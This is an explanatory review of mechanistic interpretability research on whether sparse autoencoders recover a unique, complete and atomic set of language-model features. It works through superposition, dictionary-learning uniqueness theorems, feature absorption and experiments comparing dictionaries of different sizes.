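# Do language models have a canonical sparse linear feature basis?

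## What is meant by a canonical sparse feature basis?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer changes the list, and the last layer turns it into a prediction of the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and thousands in a large one, and nobody can read it directly. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain models from the inside, therefore tries to break activations into parts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a standard tool for this, rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Calling that list of directions canonical means claiming that it is the one right list, that it is complete, and that none of its directions can be divided further. The strongest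 version of the claim adds that the model itself computes with these directions.

Single neurons, meaning single entries of the activation, would have been more convenient parts, but some respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small model with 512 neurons and found one that fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. In some parts of a model, the individual entries are arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can multiply word embeddings by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that follow, which changes the entries without changing the model's behavior. The same is true of the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output,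 according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field.

### Features as directions, and more of them than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a feature of the text, such as its being in French, as a direction in the space of activations. The activation is then the sum of the directions of all features present, each multiplied by its strength. Take a model whose activations have only two entries. Let "plural" have the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "French" the direction (0.8, −0.6). A token with plural at strength 2 and French at strength 1 has the activation

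2 · (0.6, 0.8) + 1 · (0.8, −0.6) = (2.0, 1.0).

Projecting the activation onto each feature's direction recovers that feature's strength. Multiplying the activation by the plural direction entry by entry and adding the products gives 2.0 · 0.6 + 1.0 · 0.8 = 2, and the same calculation with the French direction gives 1. Both neurons in this example depend on both features, so both are polysemantic, even though the representation is orderly.

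Only the step from features to activation is linear in this picture. Elhage and colleagues expect the features themselves to be nonlinear functions of the input, and note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. The familiar evidence for linear representation is word arithmetic, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". Barez and colleagues add that linear probes find many concepts and that pushing activations along one direction often changes behaviour as intended. They also list counterexamples and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

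A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Superposition is the idea that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the feature directions overlap a little. For example, a plane can hold three features at 120 degrees to one another, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). If only A is active, at strength 1, the projections onto A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the two false readings. If A and B are both active at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right features show up at half their strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel to (0, 0), the same activation as when none are active. The scheme works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

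Elhage and colleagues showed that a tiny ReLU network can learn superposition, storing more features than it has dimensions. They trained it to store five artificial features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, though they then interfered with one another. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on–off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82, if the neuron fires for only one feature, and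 ln 2, about 0.69, if it fires for two. Training on next-token prediction therefore favors the polysemantic neuron even where nothing is in superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation is a sum of a few directions out of many, one can try to learn the directions from the activations alone. Researchers in signal processing and neuroscience have long studied this problem, which is called sparse dictionary learning. The list of directions is the dictionary, and each direction is an atom. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), first circulated in September 2023, brought the sparse autoencoder (SAE) version of dictionary learning to language models, as did work by Bricken and colleagues a month later.

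An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x with n entries and a dictionary of m atoms,

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative values to zero. The result f(x) has m entries, one for each latent, and most of them should be zero: this is the sparse code. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's atom, which is a column of W_dec, and adds everything up to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following loss small over a great many activations:

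L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_m(x)).

The squared error encourages accurate reconstruction, and the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent values, encourages sparsity. The researcher sets the penalty's weight, λ. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The atoms are usually constrained to length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the atoms to compensate.

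As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks every latent. Suppose one atom fits an activation perfectly at strength 1. The loss for using it at strength c is (1 − c)² + λc, which is smallest at c = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the SAE uses it at strength 0.9. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the L1 term. It keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each activation, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. The researcher chooses k instead of λ, and Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range. Other variants set the threshold differently. In all of them the loss depends only on activations and doesn't measure how the rest of the model uses an atom.

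### Why "basis" is a loose word here

In linear algebra, a basis of an n-dimensional space has exactly n vectors, and every point is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. An SAE dictionary usually has far more atoms than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 atoms for 512-dimensional activations and used the term "overcomplete linear basis", although a basis in the linear algebra sense cannot be overcomplete. An overcomplete dictionary gives infinitely many ways to write the same point. With the atoms A, B and C above, the activation (0.5, 0.87) is A + B, but it is also 2A + 2B + C, because A + B + C is zero.

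Sparsity favors A + B, which has two active atoms, over the alternative, which has three. The code may be unique given the dictionary, and the dictionary may itself be unique given only a set of activations. A canonical basis requires the second kind of uniqueness. Each kind holds only under certain conditions.

### Unique, complete, atomic

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the definition in common use. Units are canonical if they are unique (there is no alternative set), complete (the set contains every feature needed) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Uniqueness has to allow for trivial differences, since reordering a dictionary's atoms, or doubling an atom's length while halving its latent's activation, does not make a different dictionary.

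Their example, slightly extended, shows that the three properties are independent. A model represents coloured shapes by adding a direction for the colour (red, green or blue) to a direction for the shape (circle, square or triangle), with all six directions at right angles to each other. Its inputs also include plain patches of colour and colourless outlines. Ignoring offsets, if an SAE has six latents and at most two can be active at once, the six original directions are the only dictionary that reconstructs every representation, and this dictionary is canonical in every sense.

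Without the patches and outlines, every input has one colour and one shape, and the dictionary is no longer unique. Adding any vector v to all three colour directions and subtracting it from all three shape directions leaves every sum of a colour and a shape unchanged, because v cancels. The new atoms point in different directions, but the dictionary is as complete as before and each latent still represents a single colour or a single shape. A TopK objective with k = 2 gives all these dictionaries the same perfect score.

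Suppose the inputs are the same coloured shapes, but only one latent can be active per input. Nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, can then reconstruct every input, and no other set of nine can. This dictionary is unique and complete, but it is not atomic, because "blue square" can still be split into blue and square.

If we return to the full set of inputs and remove the triangle direction from the canonical list, the dictionary becomes incomplete. The remaining five atoms are still the only five that reconstruct every input without a triangle, and none of them can be divided further, but they can't reconstruct the shape of a triangle. Real cases are less clear-cut, and a dictionary can fail in all three ways at once.

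### Three claims that are easy to run together

"SAEs find the model's true features" bundles several statements that need different evidence.

One is that the objective has a single best solution, up to the order and scale of the features. The activations and the loss determine mathematically whether this is true, and the vector v above shows that it can be false even with six features.

Another assumption is that training reaches the best solution. Even if there is a single optimum, training could miss it, because gradient descent starts from random weights and can settle in different places. The encoder is also limited. Finding the sparsest code for a given dictionary is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, and an SAE encoder uses only one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Bricken and colleagues preferred this encoder partly because it is weak. They worried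 that stronger methods might recover features from the activations that the model could not extract itself, since it is also built from matrix multiplications and simple nonlinearities.

The remaining claim, that the solution is what the model computes with, can fail even when the other two hold. Suppose an SAE with an L1 penalty is trained on the coloured shapes from earlier. With six atoms, a blue square needs two latents at strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ. With nine atoms, it needs one latent at strength √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so the nine-atom dictionary has the lower loss. A large enough SAE, trained flawlessly, would learn "blue square" every time, although the model in this example builds its representation from colour and shape. Leask and colleagues attribute the prediction that sparsity penalties favour such compounds to several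 earlier authors, including Bricken's group.

Because the SAE loss ignores downstream effects, interventions can provide an independent check on the claim about computation. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and deleting the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good evidence that the direction matters to the model's computation, but much weaker evidence that it is one of the model's units, because pushing along "blue square" would also have sensible effects. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, noting that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing could be one of several structures behind refusals, or only part of one.

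Barez and colleagues define "identifiable" by assuming that activations come from a true dictionary D* and true sparse codes z*, plus noise, and asking whether training recovers both. Researchers can test this directly only on artificial data, which they generate from a D* they chose. On a real model, they can check whether separate runs learn the same dictionary. If the dictionaries differ, at most one of them can be the unique true one. Agreement would not show that the shared dictionary is true, because the runs may share a bias, as runs that all settle on "blue square" would.

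Bricken's group saw this when they compared dictionaries from two small transformers that differed only in their random starting weights and in the tokens sampled for the SAEs. The median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other dictionary was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that features exist beyond a single model, but conceded that the method might be consistently producing the same artefacts. Latents with a correlation of 0.72 can also still differ considerably. The survey by Barez and colleagues reports that SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their latents.

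### Who held the strong view, and who doubted it

Hardly anyone defended the full claim explicitly, but it appears in definitions, conjectures and research plans between 2022 and 2024. Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They suggested that real networks are noisy simulations of larger, sparser ones in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, there is a definite list of features to find, one for each neuron in the imaginary larger network.

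Bricken and colleagues came closest to stating the claim. They noticed that larger dictionaries replaced one latent with several more specific ones. For example, a single latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) in a dictionary of 512 latents became three in a dictionary of 4,096. To explain this, they conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could grow without limit. Small dictionaries would then be summaries of the ideal one, and the choice of size would matter less than it seems to. Yet they were agnostic about whether models are composed of features at all or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". Later readers gave the conjecture more weight than Bricken and colleagues had.

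Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind and trained SAEs himself, named the view and argued against it in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (August 2024). He distinguished a weak linear representation hypothesis, that some features are directions, from a strong one, that all of them are. He thought the weak version was well supported but the strong one was speculative, because finding any number of linear features doesn't show that all features are linear. He also argued that much SAE work assumes every direction has a meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Together with the strong hypothesis, this assumption implies that a long enough list of features describes the model completely. Plans to list all features and check each one for safety rely on that implication.

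His objections apply to each part of the definition. He challenges the idea that a larger dictionary converges on the truth by citing a remark by Leo Gao of OpenAI that an SAE of unlimited width can keep one atom for each data point. Such a dictionary is perfectly sparse and accurate but explains nothing, so the 2023 conjecture would need a rule for where to stop before that point. He questions atomicity by asking whether "dog" is one concept or a compound of breeds, and whether "dog" and "greyhound" should both be on the list. Completeness fails if some of a model's knowledge is only tacit, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, a chess program may move its knights correctly because of many small dispositions, with no part of it that represents the rule.

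The objection about dogs seems weaker than the other two. A model could have a definite set of parts even if people cannot say which concepts are simple, and Smith allows that a network could work entirely with directions that make no sense to people. But anyone who gives up interpretability needs another test for what counts as a unit. Replying to comments on the post, Smith noted that the strong view predicts a set of ground-truth features on which a wide, well-tuned SAE should converge, and that he knew of no sign of this even in toy models. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that "is wrong" would have been the better title. He remembered the view, which he also called "SAE realism", as extremely widespread at the time and rarely spelled out.

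### Weaker positions

Giving up the full claim leaves several positions open, and they differ in what they predict.

The most cautious fallback is to claim that only some latents are canonical. These correspond to real units and reappear in every adequate training run, while the rest depend on the seed, the dictionary size or the sparsity penalty. Barez and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which frequent and semantically clear latents tend to be stable and rare or context-bound ones tend to vary. A defender would still have to show that the model uses the stable latents and that their frequency alone doesn't explain their stability.

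*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) points towards canonical subspaces. It models an activation as a sum of points on several curves or surfaces, one for each concept that is present. If every curve is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. If a concept needs a plane, as days of the week appear to, then the plane may be a property of the model even though the atoms within it are not. For example, the point (1, 1) is 1 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1), or about 1.41 · (0.71, 0.71) if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, and either pair of axes can describe every point in the plane exactly. Two runs could then find almost entirely different atoms even though groups of those atoms span the same space, so comparing single atoms would exaggerate the difference between the runs.

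The most modest position treats an SAE as a useful decomposition with no privileged status. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition", Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task, and Smith values SAEs as tools for exploration. None of them has to deny that canonical units exist, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units do. On this position, two equally good dictionaries can differ both in their atoms and in the spaces that groups of those atoms span. If such dictionaries persistently agreed on either, that would count against the position.

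## When does sparsity determine a unique dictionary?

Accurate reconstruction does almost nothing to single out a dictionary. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the atoms and z the code of one activation, so that x = Dz. For any invertible matrix M,

x = Dz = (DM⁻¹)(Mz).

For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM⁻¹ has the same number of atoms as D, and with the code Mz it reconstructs every activation as well as D does with z. In the example with (0.6, 0.8) for "plural" and (0.8, −0.6) for "French", the neuron axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) also reconstruct every activation. So does any other pair of directions that do not lie on one line.

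These rival dictionaries can use different numbers of atoms for the same activation. A token that is plural but not French has an activation along (0.6, 0.8), which takes one atom in the original dictionary and two with the neuron axes. Hillar and Sommer (2011) show in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that, for any k smaller than the number of atoms, if M turns every code with at most k active atoms into another code with at most k active atoms, then M can only reorder and rescale the entries. The definition of canonical already treats those changes as trivial. The result requires M to preserve this sparsity for every such code, but a real collection of activations contains only some of them, and whether the dictionary is unique depends on which ones.

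### Unique codes for a known dictionary

The easier case is a known dictionary, where only the code is in doubt. If two different codes give the same activation, subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of atoms that adds up to zero. How sparse the two codes can be therefore depends on the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. Donoho and Elad (2003) named this number the "spark" of the dictionary in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*.

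The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If an activation has a code with fewer than spark/2 active atoms, no other code for that activation is as sparse. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) give a short proof in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*. Subtracting one code for an activation from another leaves a combination of atoms that sums to zero, which must include at least as many atoms as the spark. Each of these atoms is active in at least one of the two codes, so if one code has fewer than spark/2 active atoms, the other must have more than spark/2. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) adds that this threshold is exact, since all codes with at most k active atoms are unique if and only if the spark is greater than 2k.

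The condition can fail with just three atoms in a plane, such as e1 = (1, 0), e2 = (0, 1) and d = (0.71, 0.71). No two of them lie on one line, but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3 and the condition covers only codes with one active atom. The activation (1, 1) can be written with two atoms, as e1 + e2, or with one, as 1.41d. If the model had produced it by adding e1 to e2, the sparsest code would be misleading. The activation (2, 1) has no one-atom code, but it equals both 2e1 + e2 and e1 + 1.41d, so counting active atoms doesn't show which is right.

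The condition allows negative strengths, but the ReLU in an SAE rules them out. For example, the three atoms A, B and C at 120 degrees to one another also have spark 3, and A + B has the shorter code −C. An SAE cannot use −C, so A + B is the sparsest code available to it. Some codes that the theorem does not cover are therefore unique in an SAE, although ruling out negative strengths does not make e1 + e2 unique.

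Computing the spark means searching through sets of atoms, and the number of sets explodes as the dictionary grows. Coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, takes one comparison per pair, or about 134 million for 16,384 atoms. It also puts a floor under the spark. Suppose that p atoms of length 1 cancel, and consider the one with the largest weight. The other p − 1 must jointly undo it, and each contributes at most μ times that weight along its direction, where μ is the coherence. So (p − 1)μ is at least 1, and

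spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

A code is therefore the unique sparsest one if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active atoms. For e1, e2 and d, the coherence μ is 0.71 and the bound is 1.2, so the guarantee again covers only codes with one active atom.

Below this bound the sparsest code is also easy to find, although the search is NP-hard in general. Bruckstein and colleagues show that minimising the sum of the absolute strengths (the L1 norm) finds it exactly, as does a greedy method that adds one atom at a time. An L1 penalty can therefore replace a count of active atoms, at least for codes this sparse. An SAE's encoder computes its code in a single pass instead of using either method.

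### The guarantee at realistic size

A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions cannot have a coherence of zero. For m atoms in n dimensions, the Welch bound gives the lowest value possible:

μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, the width of the language model GPT-2 small, the lowest possible coherence (the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms) is about 0.0352. At that coherence, (1 + 1/0.0352)/2 is about 14.7, so the guarantee covers codes with at most 14 active atoms. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often use 64 active atoms.

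At other sizes, too, coherence covers fewer active latents than SAEs use. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied SAEs with about 16,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 2B. One averages 59 active latents per token and another averages 105. For a dictionary of that size in the model's 2,304 dimensions, coherence can cover at most 26. The table also includes the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues used. The table's last column gives the most active latents that spark could cover, which is half the number of dimensions.

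| Dimensions | Atoms | Lowest possible coherence | Active atoms covered by coherence, at best | Active atoms covered by spark, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 131,072 | 0.044 | 11 | 256 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.035 | 14 | 384 |
| 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.019 | 26 | 1,152 |

The number of dimensions is the main obstacle. *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) notes that once a dictionary has at least twice as many atoms as dimensions, its coherence cannot fall much below 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. A coherence-based guarantee covers 64 active atoms only if the coherence is below 1/127, and a dictionary of 16,384 atoms needs more than 8,128 dimensions to have coherence that low.

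These are best cases, and trained dictionaries are far from them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) reports that SAE dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, because an SAE that allows only positive strengths needs one atom for each end of a two-sided feature. The atoms in such a pair have an absolute cosine similarity near 1, so the guarantee covers at most one active atom. This failure seems fairly harmless, because the sparsest code doesn't need both atoms at once, and they could be merged into one atom with a sign. But it shows that coherence is a crude measure, since one close pair among 134 million is enough to raise it to nearly 1.

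### Why 64 active atoms may still be fine

The coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary, so codes with 64 active atoms can fail it and still be unique. With probability 1, a dictionary with entries drawn at random from a normal distribution has a spark of n + 1, the highest value possible. In 768 dimensions, every code with up to 384 active atoms is then the unique sparsest code for its vector.

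Average-case results go further by covering typical codes instead of all codes. A simple version follows from linear algebra. Suppose an activation combines k independent atoms whose strengths are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. A rival set of at most k atoms can reproduce the activation only if the activation lies in the subspace that the rival set spans. Unless the two sets span the same subspace, their spans intersect in a subspace of dimension less than k, which contains the activation with probability zero. With the random dictionary above, no two different sets of k atoms span the same subspace until k reaches 768, so almost every code with up to 767 active atoms is the sparsest one for its activation. The worst-case limits of 14 and 384 are lower because they must hold for every code.

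Both arguments assume perfect reconstruction, and SAEs always leave some error. Two atoms one degree apart are linearly independent, so they do no damage to the spark, but swapping one for the other changes an activation by less than 2% of that atom's contribution. The restricted isometry property rules out such near misses. It holds at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most 2k active atoms. In words, the activation is about as long as its code, so no small set of atoms comes close to cancelling. If two codes with at most k active atoms each give activations a distance ε apart, the codes themselves are at most ε/√(1 − δ) apart.

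Checking the property directly would mean testing every set of 2k atoms, which is infeasible for a large dictionary. For many kinds of random dictionary, it holds with high probability once n is at least C · k · log(m/k), where C is a constant. With k = 64 and m = 16,384, k · log(m/k) is about 355 using natural logarithms, so 768 dimensions suffice if C is about 2 or less. This margin is too narrow for the theory to settle whether the property holds, and a trained dictionary is not random anyway.

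Coherence also gives an error bound. If a code with k active atoms reconstructs an activation to within ε, Bruckstein and colleagues state that any sparsest code within the same tolerance differs from it by at most 2ε/√(1 − μ(2k − 1)). At the lowest coherence possible in 768 dimensions, this bound grows from 2.4ε for five active atoms to 9ε for 14, the largest number it covers.

### Uniqueness when the dictionary is unknown

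An SAE has to learn the atoms as well as the codes. Hillar and Sommer prove that this problem can have a unique solution too. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most k out of m atoms, and the spark of the true dictionary is greater than 2k. Then there are sets of k · C(m, k)² codes, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m, whose activations can be reconstructed this sparsely by only one dictionary of m atoms, up to order and scale. This rules out even other dictionaries that don't meet the spark condition, which an earlier theorem did not cover. Any method that reconstructs such data perfectly with m atoms and within the sparsity limit must therefore find the original atoms, whatever its starting weights.

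The proof is easy for k = 1 because every activation lies on a line through the origin, with one line for each atom. Another dictionary with the same number of atoms must have one atom on each line, so it is the same dictionary. With k = 2, each pair of atoms spans a plane. Given enough activations from one plane, another dictionary with only two active atoms per activation must also have a pair of atoms that spans it. The atom "blue" then lies on the line where the plane of blue and square meets the plane of blue and circle. A general proof is much harder but relies on the same principle, that atoms must co-occur in enough different combinations for the overlaps between subspaces to isolate each one.

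Hillar and Sommer's construction uses every possible set of k atoms. With strengths drawn at random, k + 1 activations from each set suffice to determine the dictionary. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, weaken this requirement considerably and allow for noise. They require the sets of atoms that occur together to have the singleton intersection property, which means that the sets containing any given atom have only that atom in common. They also assume that every atom appears in the same number of sets, and that the atoms in any two sets taken together are linearly independent.

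The coloured shapes meet these conditions. Each of the nine sets contains one colour and one shape. Red occurs with circle, square and triangle, and it is the only feature those three sets share. But without the colourless outlines and plain patches, the dictionary is not unique, because we can add a vector v to every colour and subtract it from every shape without changing any colour-shape sum.

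The dictionary was not unique, even though the combinations varied, because colour and shape always had strength 1. All blue squares therefore had the same activation, and one point does not determine a plane. If the strengths vary independently, v no longer cancels, because a blue square with colour at strength 2 and shape at strength 1 has an extra v. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem then requires 16 blue squares with different ratios of colour to shape, and 16 of each other combination, for a total of 144 activations. Hillar and Sommer's random construction requires only 45, but these would have to include things that are both red and blue.

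Nobody knows in advance how many atoms a language model would need, and Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee weakens when the learned dictionary is too large. In the coloured-shapes example, an SAE with seven latents instead of six must still contain at least four of the original atoms, if it is trained on somewhat more data. With eight latents the guaranteed number falls to two, and with nine there is no guarantee. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) handles an unknown number of features by identifying the smallest set that accounts for the data, but it also assumes a limit on how many features one activation can contain.

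The required sample counts are far out of reach for a real SAE. There are about 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 64 atoms out of 16,384, while the largest SAEs train on billions of tokens. The singleton intersection property reduces the number of required sets to 16,384, because one can arrange the atoms in a circle and use every run of 64 neighbours. But the proof still requires an astronomical number of activations from each set. Garfinkle and Hillar report that in small simulations a small fraction of the theoretical number was nearly always enough, so the counts probably reflect the proof technique more than the amount of data needed.

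These theorems apply to any method that finds sufficiently sparse codes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies the SAE loss itself and proves that the true features are an optimal solution in the limit of extreme sparsity, provided that no two feature directions have a positive dot product and there are enough latents. In that limit, an activation with any features almost always has exactly one, so this is again the easy case k = 1, far below k = 64.

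### A unique optimum can be the wrong one

Sparsity can leave several dictionaries tied, but it can also select the wrong one, as the L1 penalty did with "blue square". This can happen even when the dictionary has no spare atoms. Suppose that concept A occurs on 10% of tokens and concept B on 3%, always together with A, just as the word "short" always occurs with the concept "starts with S". The model adds direction A with strength 1 whenever concept A is present, and direction B with strength 1 whenever concept B is present.

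The true dictionary {A, B} and the dictionary {A, A+B} both reconstruct perfectly. The true dictionary uses one atom on the 7% of tokens with A alone and two on the 3% with both, an average of 0.07 + 2 · 0.03 = 0.13 active atoms per token. The dictionary {A, A+B} has an atom for the combination, so it uses one atom in either case, an average of 0.10.

The 10% of tokens with nonzero activations each need at least one active atom, so the minimum average is 0.10 active atoms per token. Among two-atom dictionaries, only one with an atom along A and another along A+B reaches this minimum. The optimum is therefore unique up to order and scale, but it differs from the dictionary that generated the data. The first latent now fires for A only when B is absent. A researcher who looks at the examples that activate it will see words that start with S and may not notice that "short" is missing.

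The singleton intersection property fails here because every set of atoms that contains B also contains A. If we only required that at most two atoms be active, {A, B} and {A, A+B} would be equally good dictionaries. Minimizing the average number of active atoms favors {A, A+B}.

The L1 penalty is again lower for the combination, at about 0.11λ per token against 0.13λ if A and B are perpendicular and all atoms have length 1. In a TopK SAE the number of active latents does not change, but the combination frees a slot on "short" for another feature, which lowers the reconstruction error.

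Variation in strength helps only partly. Suppose A has strength 2 and B has strength 1 on one token, and the ratio differs on others. The dictionary {A, A+B} then needs two atoms for such tokens, as the true dictionary does, so it no longer has a lower count of active atoms. It still has a lower L1 penalty as long as A is at least as strong as B, since the total strength here is 2.41 with the combined atom and 3 without it. The best dictionary can therefore depend on whether we count active atoms or sum their strengths.

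Chanin and colleagues checked that training finds this solution. They built activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each, and trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Then they made the second feature occur only with the first, still 5% of the time. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's atom became the sum of the first two features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected. They also proved that this merger, which they call absorption, lowers the loss.

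A strong enough penalty can erase the specific concepts instead. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a parent concept, such as fruit, with several children, such as apple and banana, and examines when using the parent's atom alone gives a lower loss. Suppose each child's direction is the parent's plus a perpendicular remainder of length α, and c children are active. Coding them separately gives a loss of λc, where λ is the penalty per active atom. Using only the parent gives a loss of λ plus a squared error of cα². The parent alone therefore has the lower loss when λ exceeds α²c/(c − 1), which matches the boundary in *HiPACE*. With two active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is λ = 0.5.

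The activations alone cannot show that {A, A+B} is the wrong dictionary, because a model that stored A and A+B as its two units would produce exactly the same activations. Whether it is wrong depends on how later layers use those activations. If a later layer uses the direction A to spell the first letter, it does so for "short" as well as for other words, so a latent for A that is inactive on "short" misdescribes that computation. The training objective could also be at fault, even if the data stay the same. In a similar toy hierarchy, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that an ordinary SAE merged parent and child features, while its modified version recovered the original ones.

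### Which assumptions language models probably break

The theorems give sufficient conditions, and Garfinkle and Hillar leave open which of them are necessary. The dictionary may therefore still be unique when a condition fails. The hierarchy is a worse problem, because in that case a dictionary other than the true one demonstrably scores better.

Hierarchies are surely common in text. Every occurrence of a particular word has the same first letter, the same language and usually the same part of speech. Nelson and colleagues use a related condition in their theorem for SAEs, which requires that no two atoms always occur together and that any two atoms can occur in separate codes that share no atoms. A single latent that is active on every token would violate it. Strengths probably vary more than in the toy examples, but many properties of text, such as whether a word starts with S, are either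 present or absent. There is no obvious reason for a model to represent these properties at many different strengths.

Low coherence is also doubtful. Barez and colleagues consider high coherence "likely unavoidable" in the activations of large language models, because the models' features are correlated and their internal structure is complicated. High coherence would matter most if similar atoms were often active together. Similar atoms that never occur in or near the same contexts do less harm than the worst-case theorems suggest, and the average-case argument gives some reason for optimism.

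The theorems also assume a fixed limit on the number of active features and an error that is small compared with the features to be recovered. A long, dense passage may well put more features into one activation than a short one, and if there are more than 64, an SAE with k = 64 has to merge or omit some. Recovery is most likely to fail for rare and weak features, because the reconstruction error can be as large as their whole contribution.

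Finally, all of these results assume that a finite set of directions generated the activations. If the model instead represents some features as curves or surfaces, there is no true dictionary of this kind to recover.

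## Do larger dictionaries contain the same units as smaller ones?

Even if a finite list of directions generated the activations, nobody knows its length, so researchers train dictionaries of many sizes. If the units are canonical, a larger dictionary should contain the units a smaller one found and add those the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues developed two methods to check this, one for completeness and one for atomicity.

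### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the size each time from 768 to 98,304 latents. They then inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a procedure they call stitching. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so inserting a latent means adding its term. The latent keeps its own encoder, which determines when it fires, and its own atom, which goes into the sum. If the squared error falls, the latent supplies something the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now counts it twice.

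Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger SAE's latents by cosine similarity between atoms. A latent counts as novel if its atom has a similarity below 0.7 to every atom in the smaller SAE. Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE usually lowered the error. Adding the others, called reconstruction latents, usually raised it, so they had to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues linked all pairs of atoms across the two SAEs with similarity above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a whole.

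Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the rise in the larger SAE. Adding all 657 novel latents cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, which closed about half of the gap between the two SAEs. Leask and colleagues moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288 by alternating additions and swaps. The method also worked on two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but it required a threshold of 0.4, so the threshold is a rule of thumb rather than a natural boundary.

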